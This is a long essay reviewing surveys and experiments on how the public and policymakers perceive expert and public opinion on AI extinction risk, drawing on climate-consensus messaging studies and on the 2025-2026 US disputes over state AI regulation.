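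Resigning is usually a greater sacrifice than signing a letter, so it is better evidence of sincerity, but it is still evidence about one person. Coxon also made a claim about colleagues, and had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years in total, long enough to hear what many of them thought. Marcus adds that such thinking was "presumably not universal" there. Only a survey of the staff could show how common it was, and none seems to have been published.

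Many news reports made these individual views look like the views of a whole field. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* puts Hubinger's personal estimate in its headline, where Gizmodo had earlier put the median of more than a thousand answers. Axios quotes estimates from famous people, including Hinton's 10–20% and Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. A reader who took 10–20% as typical of AI researchers would overestimate the median answer to the general question by 5 to 15 points.

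Axios also points out that a 10% figure may mean different things to researchers and the public. Researchers in a laboratory can use it to express great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public may hear it as they would a warning from an aircraft engineer. Readers who remember the number correctly can therefore still misjudge how confident the researchers are.

Readers can also easily count the same people twice. Coxon and Hubinger had both signed "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei had signed both that letter and the 2023 statement. Someone who treats the two letters and the September warnings as coming from three separate groups will overestimate the number of worried experts.

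Among the sceptics who replied, Ball called Coxon a "junior researcher" and quoted the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Marcus, who also rejects the prediction of extinction, thought it absurd to call Coxon entry-level. LeCun told Forlini that Amodei was "deluded", which supports part of what Coxon said because it implies that Amodei sincerely believes his own warnings.

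These replies are also the opinions of individuals, and sceptics can be as selective as their opponents. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) presents nine experts who warn that AI could kill everyone. It could have found nine such people whether 1% or 90% of researchers agreed with them. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* asked five experts, and three said no. Even if it had chosen them at random, the true share of experts who would say no could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

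## Experiments that tell people what others think

If people misjudge what others think because they have never seen a survey, the simplest remedy is to show them the results of one. Researchers have tested this mostly on climate change, using *consensus messages*, which state what share of experts or of the public holds a view. Climate change is also the subject on which researchers have best measured these misjudgments.

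### Americans and climate policy

In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022), Sparkman, Geiger and Weber asked 6,119 US adults what percentage of Americans supported four major climate policies and what percentage were at least somewhat concerned about climate change. They took the true figures from national polls that a Yale University programme had run in the same year through the same survey company, using the same descriptions of the policies.

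| | Actual share | Average guess | Perception error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about climate change | 66% | 43% | −23 |
| Tax on fossil fuel companies, returned to Americans as tax breaks | 67% | 37% | −30 |
| Wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% | −37 |
| All electricity from renewable sources | 66% | 40% | −26 |
| Green New Deal | 66% | 38% | −28 |

On each item, between 79% and 88% of respondents guessed too low. Supporters of these policies outnumbered opponents by about two to one or more, yet the average respondent thought supporters were a minority. People estimated opinion in their own state no more accurately than in the country as a whole.

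The habit of guessing too close to 50% can't explain errors like these, because it might turn a true 66% into a guess of 60%, but not 40%. Projection can't explain them either, since most Americans supported the policies and would have overestimated support if they had assumed others agreed with them. Projection probably does explain why Republicans' guesses were 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats', but even Democrats put support below half.

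Respondents who followed conservative news or lived in more conservative states made larger errors, whatever their own politics. Sparkman and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence of what causes the errors. They also mention that people's ideas of public opinion can lag decades behind real changes.

Some of the error may come from the polls, because people may readily tell a pollster that they support an attractively described policy. Sparkman and colleagues argue that the same description should also raise people's guesses about how many others support it, but this holds only if the people guessing realise how easily others agree.

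### People learn the figure but rarely act on it

The errors were smaller in the 11-country study by Geiger and colleagues, which asked about belief in human-caused climate change instead of support for policies. In every country, people guessed on average that more than 60% of their compatriots held this belief, so they knew it was the majority view.

Geiger and colleagues then tested a consensus message. They reminded all participants of their own estimates and showed half of them the true figure for their country, from a 2020 poll. Among participants who accepted that humans contribute to climate change, those who saw the figure were 0.05 standard deviations more willing to express their opinion to strangers, a difference small enough that it could be zero. The message had no effect on how much people would change their own lifestyles, how high a priority they thought the government should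 give climate change, or whether they thought people in their country could work together to prevent its effects.

Participants might not have believed the figure, so the team repeated the experiment with 219 people in Brazil, where the true share was 88%. Those who saw this figure then estimated the share at 73% on average, compared with 64% in the other group. The message therefore raised their estimates, but the average was still 15 points too low immediately afterwards.

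Earlier experiments had often found larger effects, but many used invented figures that were more impressive than the real ones. The message may also have been about the wrong thing, because someone who learns that most Brazilians believe in climate change still doesn't know whether other Brazilians will do anything about it.

Even a small increase in willingness to speak could matter if it spreads. Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand (2026), in *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance*, model how people form beliefs about others partly from what they see others say or do. If *p* is the share of people who publicly support a change and *q* the share who publicly oppose it, the average position that everyone observes is:

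(*p* − *q*) / (*p* + *q*)

The result runs from −1 (all visible opinion is against) to +1 (all in favour), and the formula leaves out people who stay silent. Suppose that 60% of a population privately favours a change, but only 10% say so, while 20% speak against it. The formula gives −0.33, as if two thirds of the population were opposed. If another 10% spoke in favour, visible opinion would be evenly split, and more supporters might then feel safe to speak.

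In Gavrilets and colleagues' model, accurate information works best in societies that tolerate dissent. Where dissent is risky, they recommend making it safer to speak, for example through anonymity. They have not fitted the model closely to data from real countries. Geiger and colleagues did not follow participants to see whether they spoke up.

### The gateway belief model

Messages about experts might do more than messages about the public, because experts know more about the subject. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* explains that people often treat agreement among experts as a sign that a claim is correct, which saves them from having to study the science. The *gateway belief model* describes how this could lead to support for policy:

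1. A message raises a person's estimate of how many scientists agree.
2. The higher estimate strengthens the person's belief that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and makes them more worried.
3. These changes increase their support for action.

van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, tested the model on 1,104 Americans. Some read one of several versions of the message that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Everyone answered the same questions before and after, on scales from 0 to 100. The message raised estimates of the scientific consensus by 12.8 points compared with a control group.

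The later effects were much smaller. For each extra point of perceived consensus, belief that climate change was happening rose by 0.12 points and belief that humans cause it by 0.15. We can multiply the published coefficients to follow the message's effect through the model:

belief that it is happening: 12.8 × 0.12 = 1.54

belief that humans cause it: 12.8 × 0.15 = 1.92

worry: 12.8 × 0.07 + 1.54 × 0.07 + 1.92 × 0.13 = 1.25

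support for action: 1.54 × 0.08 + 1.92 × 0.08 + 1.25 × 0.19 = 0.51

A message that changed people's estimate of the consensus by almost 13 points raised their support for action by about half a point out of 100.

Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, repeated the test with 10,527 people. The participants were not representative of their countries, and more than two thirds had a university degree. Before reading anything, they underestimated the consensus by 12 points on average.

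| Effect of the 97% message on | United States, 2015 (points out of 100) | 27 countries, 2024 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific consensus | 12.8 | 0.47 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 1.54 | 0.06 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 1.92 | 0.10 |
| Worry | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.51 | 0.02 |

The two columns use different units, but the effect shrinks similarly in both, to about a twenty-fifth of its original size by the last step. If we picked at random one person who had read the message and one who had not, the reader would give the higher estimate of the consensus about 63% of the time, but would support action more strongly only about 51% of the time. The 27-country result for support is also compatible with no effect.

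The evidence for the later steps is weaker too. Van der Linden and colleagues randomized who read the message, so the message must have caused the change in perceived consensus, but they could not randomize whose perception would change. People whose estimates rose most also became more worried, but some of them may have paid more attention or given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

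### Partisans and repetition

Some critics, including Kahan and colleagues, doubt that consensus messages can persuade people whose political identity is at stake. They expect such people to reject unwelcome evidence and perhaps become more entrenched. They also point out that Americans' perception of the scientific consensus on climate change barely changed over a decade of public campaigns.

van der Linden and colleagues found the opposite of the first prediction, as the message affected Republicans more than Democrats. In the 27 countries, too, people on the right and people with little trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates at least as much as others did. This doesn't mean that they are easier to persuade. They started with lower estimates, so they had further to go. Studies in the United States have disagreed about whether conservatives respond less, but Većkalov and colleagues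 cite two meta-analyses that found no difference by ideology.

Van der Linden and colleagues argue that past campaigns reached too few people and had to compete with misinformation. They also argue that if one short message has a small effect, a campaign that repeats it could have a larger one. But Većkalov and colleagues found that the message corrected people's estimates less if they already knew it, which suggests that later repetitions would have less effect than the first.

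The critics are therefore probably wrong that partisans ignore the message, but right to doubt that it changes much beyond people's idea of what scientists think. Većkalov and colleagues conclude that a single message is not enough to change people's preferences on major policies.

### What agreement says about the scientists

The size of a consensus can also change what people think of the scientists. If 97% of a field agrees, its members may be skilled enough to have found the truth, or they may all share the same bias. *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) tested which explanation Americans infer. Participants imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans cause climate change. At each level, they rated their own belief and the skill and bias of scientists on both sides.

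Among the 847 people who received no other information, each extra point of consensus raised belief in human-caused climate change by 0.24 points on average. It also raised the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11. Perceived skill affected belief more than perceived bias did. Together, these two judgements accounted for about 45% of the effect of consensus on belief. In two further samples they accounted for 40% and 9%, so their importance is uncertain.

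For about a quarter of participants, belief tended to fall as the consensus rose. When it rose from 97% to 99%, belief fell for 54%, perhaps because near-unanimity looked suspicious. But 97% and 99% are so close that many of these changes may be random. If people had moved a slider slightly at random each time, about half would have moved it down.

Orchinik and colleagues also gave some participants a paragraph on the long history of climate science, which raised their belief by a further 2.4 points. People who warn of an AI catastrophe would find it harder to write such a paragraph, because their field is young and the event they predict has never happened. The Politico poll found that those who run AI companies also face suspicion about their motives.

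### The expert argument that lowered people's estimates

AI Impacts informally tried to find out which arguments for AI risk persuade the public. The group had collected the main arguments in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024). One is that people will build capable AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a poll in which Americans estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. Each then read one argument, rated how compelling it was and gave a new estimate.

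About 500 people took part in the main round. Before reading anything, their median estimate was 11% and their mean was 24%. After reading, 20% gave a higher estimate, 15% gave a lower one and 65% gave the same one. The average rose by about 1.3 points.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, and estimates fell among the people who read it. This surprised AI Impacts, because campaigners use the argument constantly. The argument did even worse than a control argument, which was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

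Readers of the post noticed a likely reason in the argument's claim that experts give human extinction "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)". Someone who had just answered 11% would learn that experts were less worried. Moving a third of the way towards the experts' 5% would lower that person's estimate to 9%, and would lower an estimate of 24% to about 18%. These people would be responding sensibly to the message, much as Americans do when they learn that 97% of climate scientists agree.

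If the explanation is right, people who started below 5% should have raised their estimates after reading the argument. The fall should also have been smaller among people who chose from a set of ranges, because their initial estimates were lower than those of people who typed a number or used a slider. AI Impacts has published the answers, so anyone can check both predictions.

The result for the expert opinion argument may be noise, however. AI Impacts calls its poll "small and scrappy". With 500 people and eleven arguments, only about 45 people read each argument, and if a typical 35% of them changed their estimate, the result for expert opinion depends on about 16 people. Other results also suggest a lot of noise. Participants rated the argument about music the third most compelling, and one person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%.

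A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested quoting individual experts instead, such as Hinton, with LeCun for comparison. That would probably move estimates more, because their views are more extreme, but it would tell people less about what researchers in general think.

### Larger experiments on AI

Later studies of messages about AI are more rigorous, but none appears to have told people how many researchers think an AI catastrophe is likely.

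The closest study is *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), which tested the gateway belief model on the benefits of AI. In two experiments, people who read that scientists agreed gave higher estimates of the consensus. Higher estimates were linked to more favourable beliefs and more hope, which were in turn linked to support for AI research. People therefore seem willing to take cues from scientists about AI. But the effect on support was indirect, so the later steps have the same weakness as in the climate studies. The study also doesn't show that a warning would work equally well, because people may need less persuading to hope for useful technology than to fear extinction.

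Forecasts about AI seem to change policy preferences as little as the climate messages did. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 US adults. According to ScienceBlog, they ran it in March 2024. Participants read a forecast that transformative AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or no forecast. The earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but no more supportive of retraining programmes or a universal basic income.

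The subject of extinction may also weaken the effect of telling people what experts think about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

Longer discussion may have a larger effect than a one-line message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the Harvard audience's median estimate rose from 50% to 70% after a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions. Of the people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. But only 89 people answered both surveys, they had chosen to attend an event about a book that predicts extinction,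 and there was no comparison group. The audience also heard arguments, so the rise is weak evidence of how seeing a survey figure would change people's estimates.

In *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026), an experiment with 635 Chinese adults varied whether information about AI came from scientists, governments, AI companies or other sources. This design can test whom people believe about AI's risks, but testing a consensus message would also require varying how many scientists agree.

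### A divided field has no 97% to report

Field warns that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, and compares it with scepticism about climate science. But people concerned about AI risk can't simply copy the climate message that experts agree, because AI researchers disagree widely about the danger.

The climate message works partly because almost everyone who is wrong about the consensus underestimates it. The true figure is 97%, so a guess can be at most 3 points too high. In 2023, 47% of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more, a share that people can easily overestimate or underestimate. An accurate message would raise some estimates and lower others, and might leave the average almost unchanged.

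A large majority also leaves readers less room to choose their own experts. In the earlier example, each reader accepted 90% of the researchers who shared their view as experts, but only half of the others. The same habit has very different results in a united field and a divided one:

| Share of the field that is concerned | Share of "experts" a concerned reader counts as concerned | Share a sceptical reader counts as concerned |
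|---|---|---|
| 97% | 98% | 95% |
| 47% | 61% | 33% |

When 97% of experts agree, even a sceptic who rejects half of the concerned researchers has to admit that nearly all experts disagree with them, but when only 47% agree, each reader can still conclude that most experts share their view.

*Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* cites an experiment in which news reports that gave sceptics disproportionate space lowered readers' estimates of the climate consensus. Journalists covering climate can avoid this by giving sceptics less space, but a report on AI risk that quoted only one side would misrepresent the field.

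Campaigners could instead use statements on which researchers agree more. For example, 70% said in 2023 that safety research deserves higher priority. But even that majority may be too small to persuade many people. Većkalov and colleagues found that adding that 88% of climate experts call climate change a crisis did not make people more worried or more supportive of action than the 97% figure alone. They suggest that 88% may not be high enough, although participants had also guessed that figure fairly accurately beforehand, so they had little to learn from it.

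A message about public opinion on AI would face the same problem if people already know roughly what others think. In September 2026, 64% of Americans thought that AI was developing too fast, close to the share who supported most of the climate policies. If Americans believe that only 40% hold this view, as they did for the climate policies, telling them the actual figure could correct a large error, but no poll appears to have asked them to estimate it.

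## Effects on AI policy

Mistaken beliefs about other people's opinions could do more harm among lawmakers than among the general public, because lawmakers can act on them. Researchers have found large errors of this kind among American politicians and their staff on subjects such as guns and health care, but nobody appears to have measured whether lawmakers misjudge opinion on AI, or shown that such a mistake changed a law. The only good evidence from AI policy is that campaigners have used claims about public opinion in disputes over legislation.

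### Politicians misjudge their own voters

*Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) describes an October 2014 survey in which about 1,800 candidates for US state legislatures estimated what percentage of people in their district agreed with various policies. About a fifth of the candidates contacted replied, and 950 of those who replied went on to win seats. The true figures came from a survey of 56,200 Americans with nearly the same wording about the same policies.

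| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate | Perception error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% | −36 |
| Ban assault rifles | 57% | 39% | −18 |
| Give legal status to working illegal immigrants without felony convictions | 46% | 37% | −9 |
| Let same-sex couples marry | 57% | 50% | −7 |
| Let police question anyone they suspect of being in the country illegally | 38% | 50% | +12 |

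On all seven issues in the survey, politicians overestimated how conservative their voters were. Even Democrats did, though by less than Republicans. As with Americans' guesses about climate policy, neither guessing too close to 50% nor projection can fully explain the errors.

Politicians knew how their district compared with others. They gave higher estimates where support for a policy was higher, but almost everywhere they overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Broockman and Skovron suspect that this is because conservatives were more likely to contact politicians. In 2008, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their representative in the US House. In earlier decades, when the parties' supporters were more equally active, politicians' errors did not seem to be consistently conservative or liberal.

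If this explanation is right, we can't infer from politicians' errors on guns which way they misjudge opinion on AI, because that would depend on who contacts them about AI. An office might underestimate support for regulation if it hears mainly from technology companies, or overestimate it if it hears mainly from worried parents.

Politicians also depend on their staff to tell them what voters want. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) surveyed 101 chiefs of staff and other senior aides in August 2016. In their own state or district, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Only 9.6% of the aides invited took part, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the sample alone is unlikely to explain errors this one-sided.

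Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it, as would be expected from projection.

Over 80% of these aides said that voters' opinions or messages were extremely or very important to the advice they gave. Their offices log every call, letter and email, and count how many people want the member to vote for or against a bill. But this count leaves out everyone who doesn't contact the office. A close election did not generally make aides more accurate about voters' opinions.

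Contact with interest groups may have made aides less accurate about their constituents' views. Aides who dealt more with business and conservative groups than with liberal and mass-membership ones made larger errors. That could be a coincidence, but Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also ran an experiment in which aides were more likely to think a letter about a policy represented their constituents' views if it came from businesses than if it came from ordinary constituents.

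### Officials and lobbyists project their own views

Many of the people who shape laws are unelected. *Political Elites Are More Supportive of Progressive Policies Than the Average Voter* (Furnas and LaPira, 2021) describes a survey of over 3,500 public servants and other political elites about ten policy proposals. In later work, Furnas and LaPira asked unelected elites, such as lobbyists, federal officials and political journalists, how much they thought the public supported ten policies, and compared their estimates with the answers of likely voters.

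In the Niskanen Center podcast *Elites Misperceive the Public* (2024), Furnas said that people who strongly supported a policy overestimated public support for it by about 12 percentage points, and strong opponents underestimated it by about 12. Baldwin, Becker and colleagues put both errors at about 10 points in *A comment on "The people think what I think"*. The pattern hardly varied between occupations, and strong partisans were no less accurate than weak ones.

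Furnas and LaPira found no general tendency to overestimate how conservative the public is. Furnas suggests that elected politicians hear more from older and wealthier people, who tend to be conservative, whereas most unelected officials don't get such messages. The choice of policies may also have affected the result, because most of the ten were associated with the Democrats.

Policymakers' errors about public opinion on AI could matter much more if they resemble the errors on gun control than if they resemble those Furnas found. Suppose 70% of voters support a new safety rule for AI companies. A lobbyist who strongly opposes the rule and underestimates support by 12 points would put it at 58%, still a clear majority. A politician who underestimates support by 36 points, as on background checks, would put it at 34% and might think voting for the rule was risky.

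### What policymakers have told researchers about AI

Existing surveys of policymakers about AI mainly measure the policymakers' own views. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. They asked how officials expected AI to affect their communities and the country, and which regulations they favoured, but do not appear to have asked what their constituents thought. *How New Issues Become Polarized* studied state legislators' own attitudes, at a time when states had considered more than 150 bills on AI and algorithms.

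HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 57% of congressional aides who responded to a survey supported a mix of federal and state regulation of AI, with almost no difference between the parties. If aides project their own views about AI onto voters, most would expect voters to want states to keep a role. Polls suggest that most voters do, so projection could make many aides' estimates of voter opinion more accurate on this question.

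### The dispute over state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that President Trump's spending and tax bill originally included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. States that passed such laws would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. Opponents included state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

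Campaigners cited public opinion to oppose the moratorium. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* reports that 70% of voters, including 68% of Republicans, said Congress should not prohibit states from regulating AI and technology "because it could roll back protections for kids and teens from online dangers". The organisation, which advises families on media, had also led a coalition of 77 groups that asked congressional leaders to reject the ban.

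This claim was probably right about which side had the majority. Reviewing earlier research, Hatz and colleagues report that most of the public favoured regulating AI and that AI experts broadly supported it too. Government Technology describes a later University of Maryland survey in which majorities of Republicans and Democrats supported proposed regulations. But people can want AI rules without caring whether Congress or their state writes them. Common Sense Media's question also mentioned children, which gave respondents a reason to oppose the ban, so its 70% figure may overstate opposition.

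The Senate dropped the moratorium, but the dispute returned in 2026, when campaigners opposed a new federal bill that would limit state AI laws. Tech Oversight Project (2026) polled Representative Jay Obernolte's California district and found that 56% of respondents opposed his "efforts to weaken" the state's laws on catastrophic AI risk. A politician may have found it more threatening that 43% said they would be less likely to support a candidate who favoured weakening those laws. But people who would never have voted for Obernolte could also give that answer, so the poll doesn't show how many votes he would lose over the issue.

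In the same month, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters across the country about state laws without mentioning children or any politician:

| Who should regulate AI? | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| States, until Congress passes federal rules | 50% |
| States, with no such limit | 20% |
| Not the states at all | 16% |
| Not sure | 14% |

Opponents of a federal ban can cite the 70% of voters who want states to have some authority, the same figure that Common Sense Media reported. Supporters of a national law that replaces state rules can cite 66%, by adding the 50% in the first row to the 16% who want no state rules at all. Both majorities include the 50% in the first row. A lawmaker who hears only the 70% or only the 66% may think that voters reject any limit on state laws, or that they would accept almost any federal law that replaces them.

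Campaigners in Britain have also been able to cite polls against their government. *Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI* (Perrigo, 2025) reported that one poll showed the public wanted far stricter AI rules than the government did. Ministers may know what people want and disagree, so a gap like this does not show that they have misread the public.

When US President Trump dismissed the extinction warnings in autumn 2026, he was expressing his own view of the danger, not what he thought others believed, so his dismissal is not evidence of misjudged opinion either.

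### Polls by campaign groups

Polls by campaign groups matter partly because congressional offices use them. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues note that aides, especially in the House, can't regularly run representative polls of their constituents. The researchers expect aides to rely instead on sources such as meetings, local media and interest groups' polls. A group's poll of a single district may be the only local polling data that district's office has.

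The AI Policy Institute's survey shows how much a poll result can depend on the alternative offered. 57% of voters chose to ban local data centres when the alternative was to allow them without any AI-specific rules, but 38% did when the alternative was to allow them with safety and security rules.

The institute's headline result has a similar weakness. Mandatory safety standards beat "no regulation" by 78% to 8%, but the description of the standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while the alternative made users responsible for any illegal activity. Few politicians would defend an option that extreme. When the alternative was company-led standards, 62% preferred government-led ones. 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but respondents weren't asked to choose between that and anything else.

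The institute defends its results by saying that it tested them in several ways. It paired most policies with their strongest objection, asked about federal oversight in eight forms, and published the full wording and results. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78%, and at least five people favoured it for every two who opposed it. A lawmaker who remembered only the highest figure might overestimate support by up to 19 points, but would be right that most voters want oversight.

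This is a good defence of the survey, but a weaker one of the institute's summary. The institute states in one heading that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but only 61% of Republicans preferred government-led safety standards. The sample also came from opt-in online panels. The institute adjusted it to match likely voters, but such adjustments can't fully correct for differences between people who join panels and people who don't.

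Other pollsters' results suggest that the institute's survey is broadly correct. In that survey, 84% wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control of AI, and the AP-NORC poll found a majority nearly as large for keeping AI under human control. Advocacy polls are more likely to mislead lawmakers about how strongly voters feel than about which side has the majority.

### Did a mistake change an outcome?

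For a mistaken belief about public opinion to change an AI law, some lawmakers would have to be wrong about whether voters supported a measure, and vote differently because of that mistake. There would also have to be enough of these lawmakers to change the result.

Suppose 100 legislators vote 55 to 45 for a bill to override state AI laws, and 40 of the 55 wrongly think their voters support it. If learning the truth would change the votes of 10% of these 40, four would switch and the bill would still pass 51 to 49. If it would change 15%, six would switch and the bill would fail 49 to 51. The legislators are equally wrong in both cases, so measuring their error would not be enough to tell whether it changed the outcome.

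Some evidence suggests that better information about constituents' opinions can change how legislators vote. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments in which a few dozen calls from constituents, or a single poll of the district, had this effect. None of the experiments was about AI, and the effect may be smaller on issues where legislators have firm views or face strong party pressure.

Lobbying may also explain why some laws differ from what voters want. The 2025 moratorium was widely seen as a win for AI companies, which feared that state regulations would slow development. A lawmaker could support it to please the companies while knowing that voters disagreed. In Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues' survey, about 45% of aides reported changing their opinion about legislation after a group gave their member a campaign contribution. The survey used a method that hid what each aide had admitted,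 to make it easier to answer honestly.

Lobbying may work partly by causing lawmakers and their aides to misjudge public opinion. If aides treat letters from businesses as evidence of what constituents want, a company can change what the aides believe about voters without changing what they think of the policy. Evidence that lobbying influenced a vote would therefore not show that the lawmaker had judged public opinion correctly.

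Lawmakers may also vote against public opinion because they worry about competition with China. The AI Policy Institute lists, among the arguments against regulation, that regulating too early could let China gain a strategic advantage. The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, replies that voters still prefer a cautious approach when pollsters mention China. Even if that is right, a lawmaker who thinks national security is at stake may decide that voters are mistaken.

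The simplest explanation may be that few people vote based on AI policy. Lawmakers who know this can ignore public opinion on AI even if they understand it correctly. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that does not mean it will decide their votes.

The Center for AI Policy argues that public support often comes years before legislation, and gives marijuana legalisation, term limits and universal health insurance as examples. Polls on all three are easy to find, yet majorities have still waited a long time, so we should be careful about blaming delays on policymakers misjudging public opinion. *Lost in Translation* (2025) argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens' concerns about AI. If so, giving them more accurate polls would not help much.

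The 2025 moratorium is the clearest case so far, but it is weak evidence that misjudging public opinion affected the outcome. The Senate dropped the moratorium, as most voters wanted according to polls. Its supporters may have underestimated the opposition at first, but they could hardly have missed it by the end. Government Technology reports that the administration then released an AI Action Plan that could make states choose between enforcing their AI rules and keeping federal funding. Ignorance of public opinion is a poor explanation for this second attempt, because the first had failed so visibly.

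Researchers could test whether misjudging public opinion on AI affects legislators' votes by sending an accurate poll to a random half of legislators before a vote and comparing how the two halves voted. Getting legislators to use the poll might be difficult. PoliSciData's *Beyond the Dashboard* describes two field experiments in which researchers invited legislative staff to look at accurate data on constituents' opinions, but legislators continued to misjudge those opinions. Correcting a belief may also leave a politician's position unchanged. In the Niskanen Center podcast, the political scientist Adam Thal described a study of politicians who overestimated how many of their constituents were struggling financially. Their policy opinions changed little after they learned the true figures.
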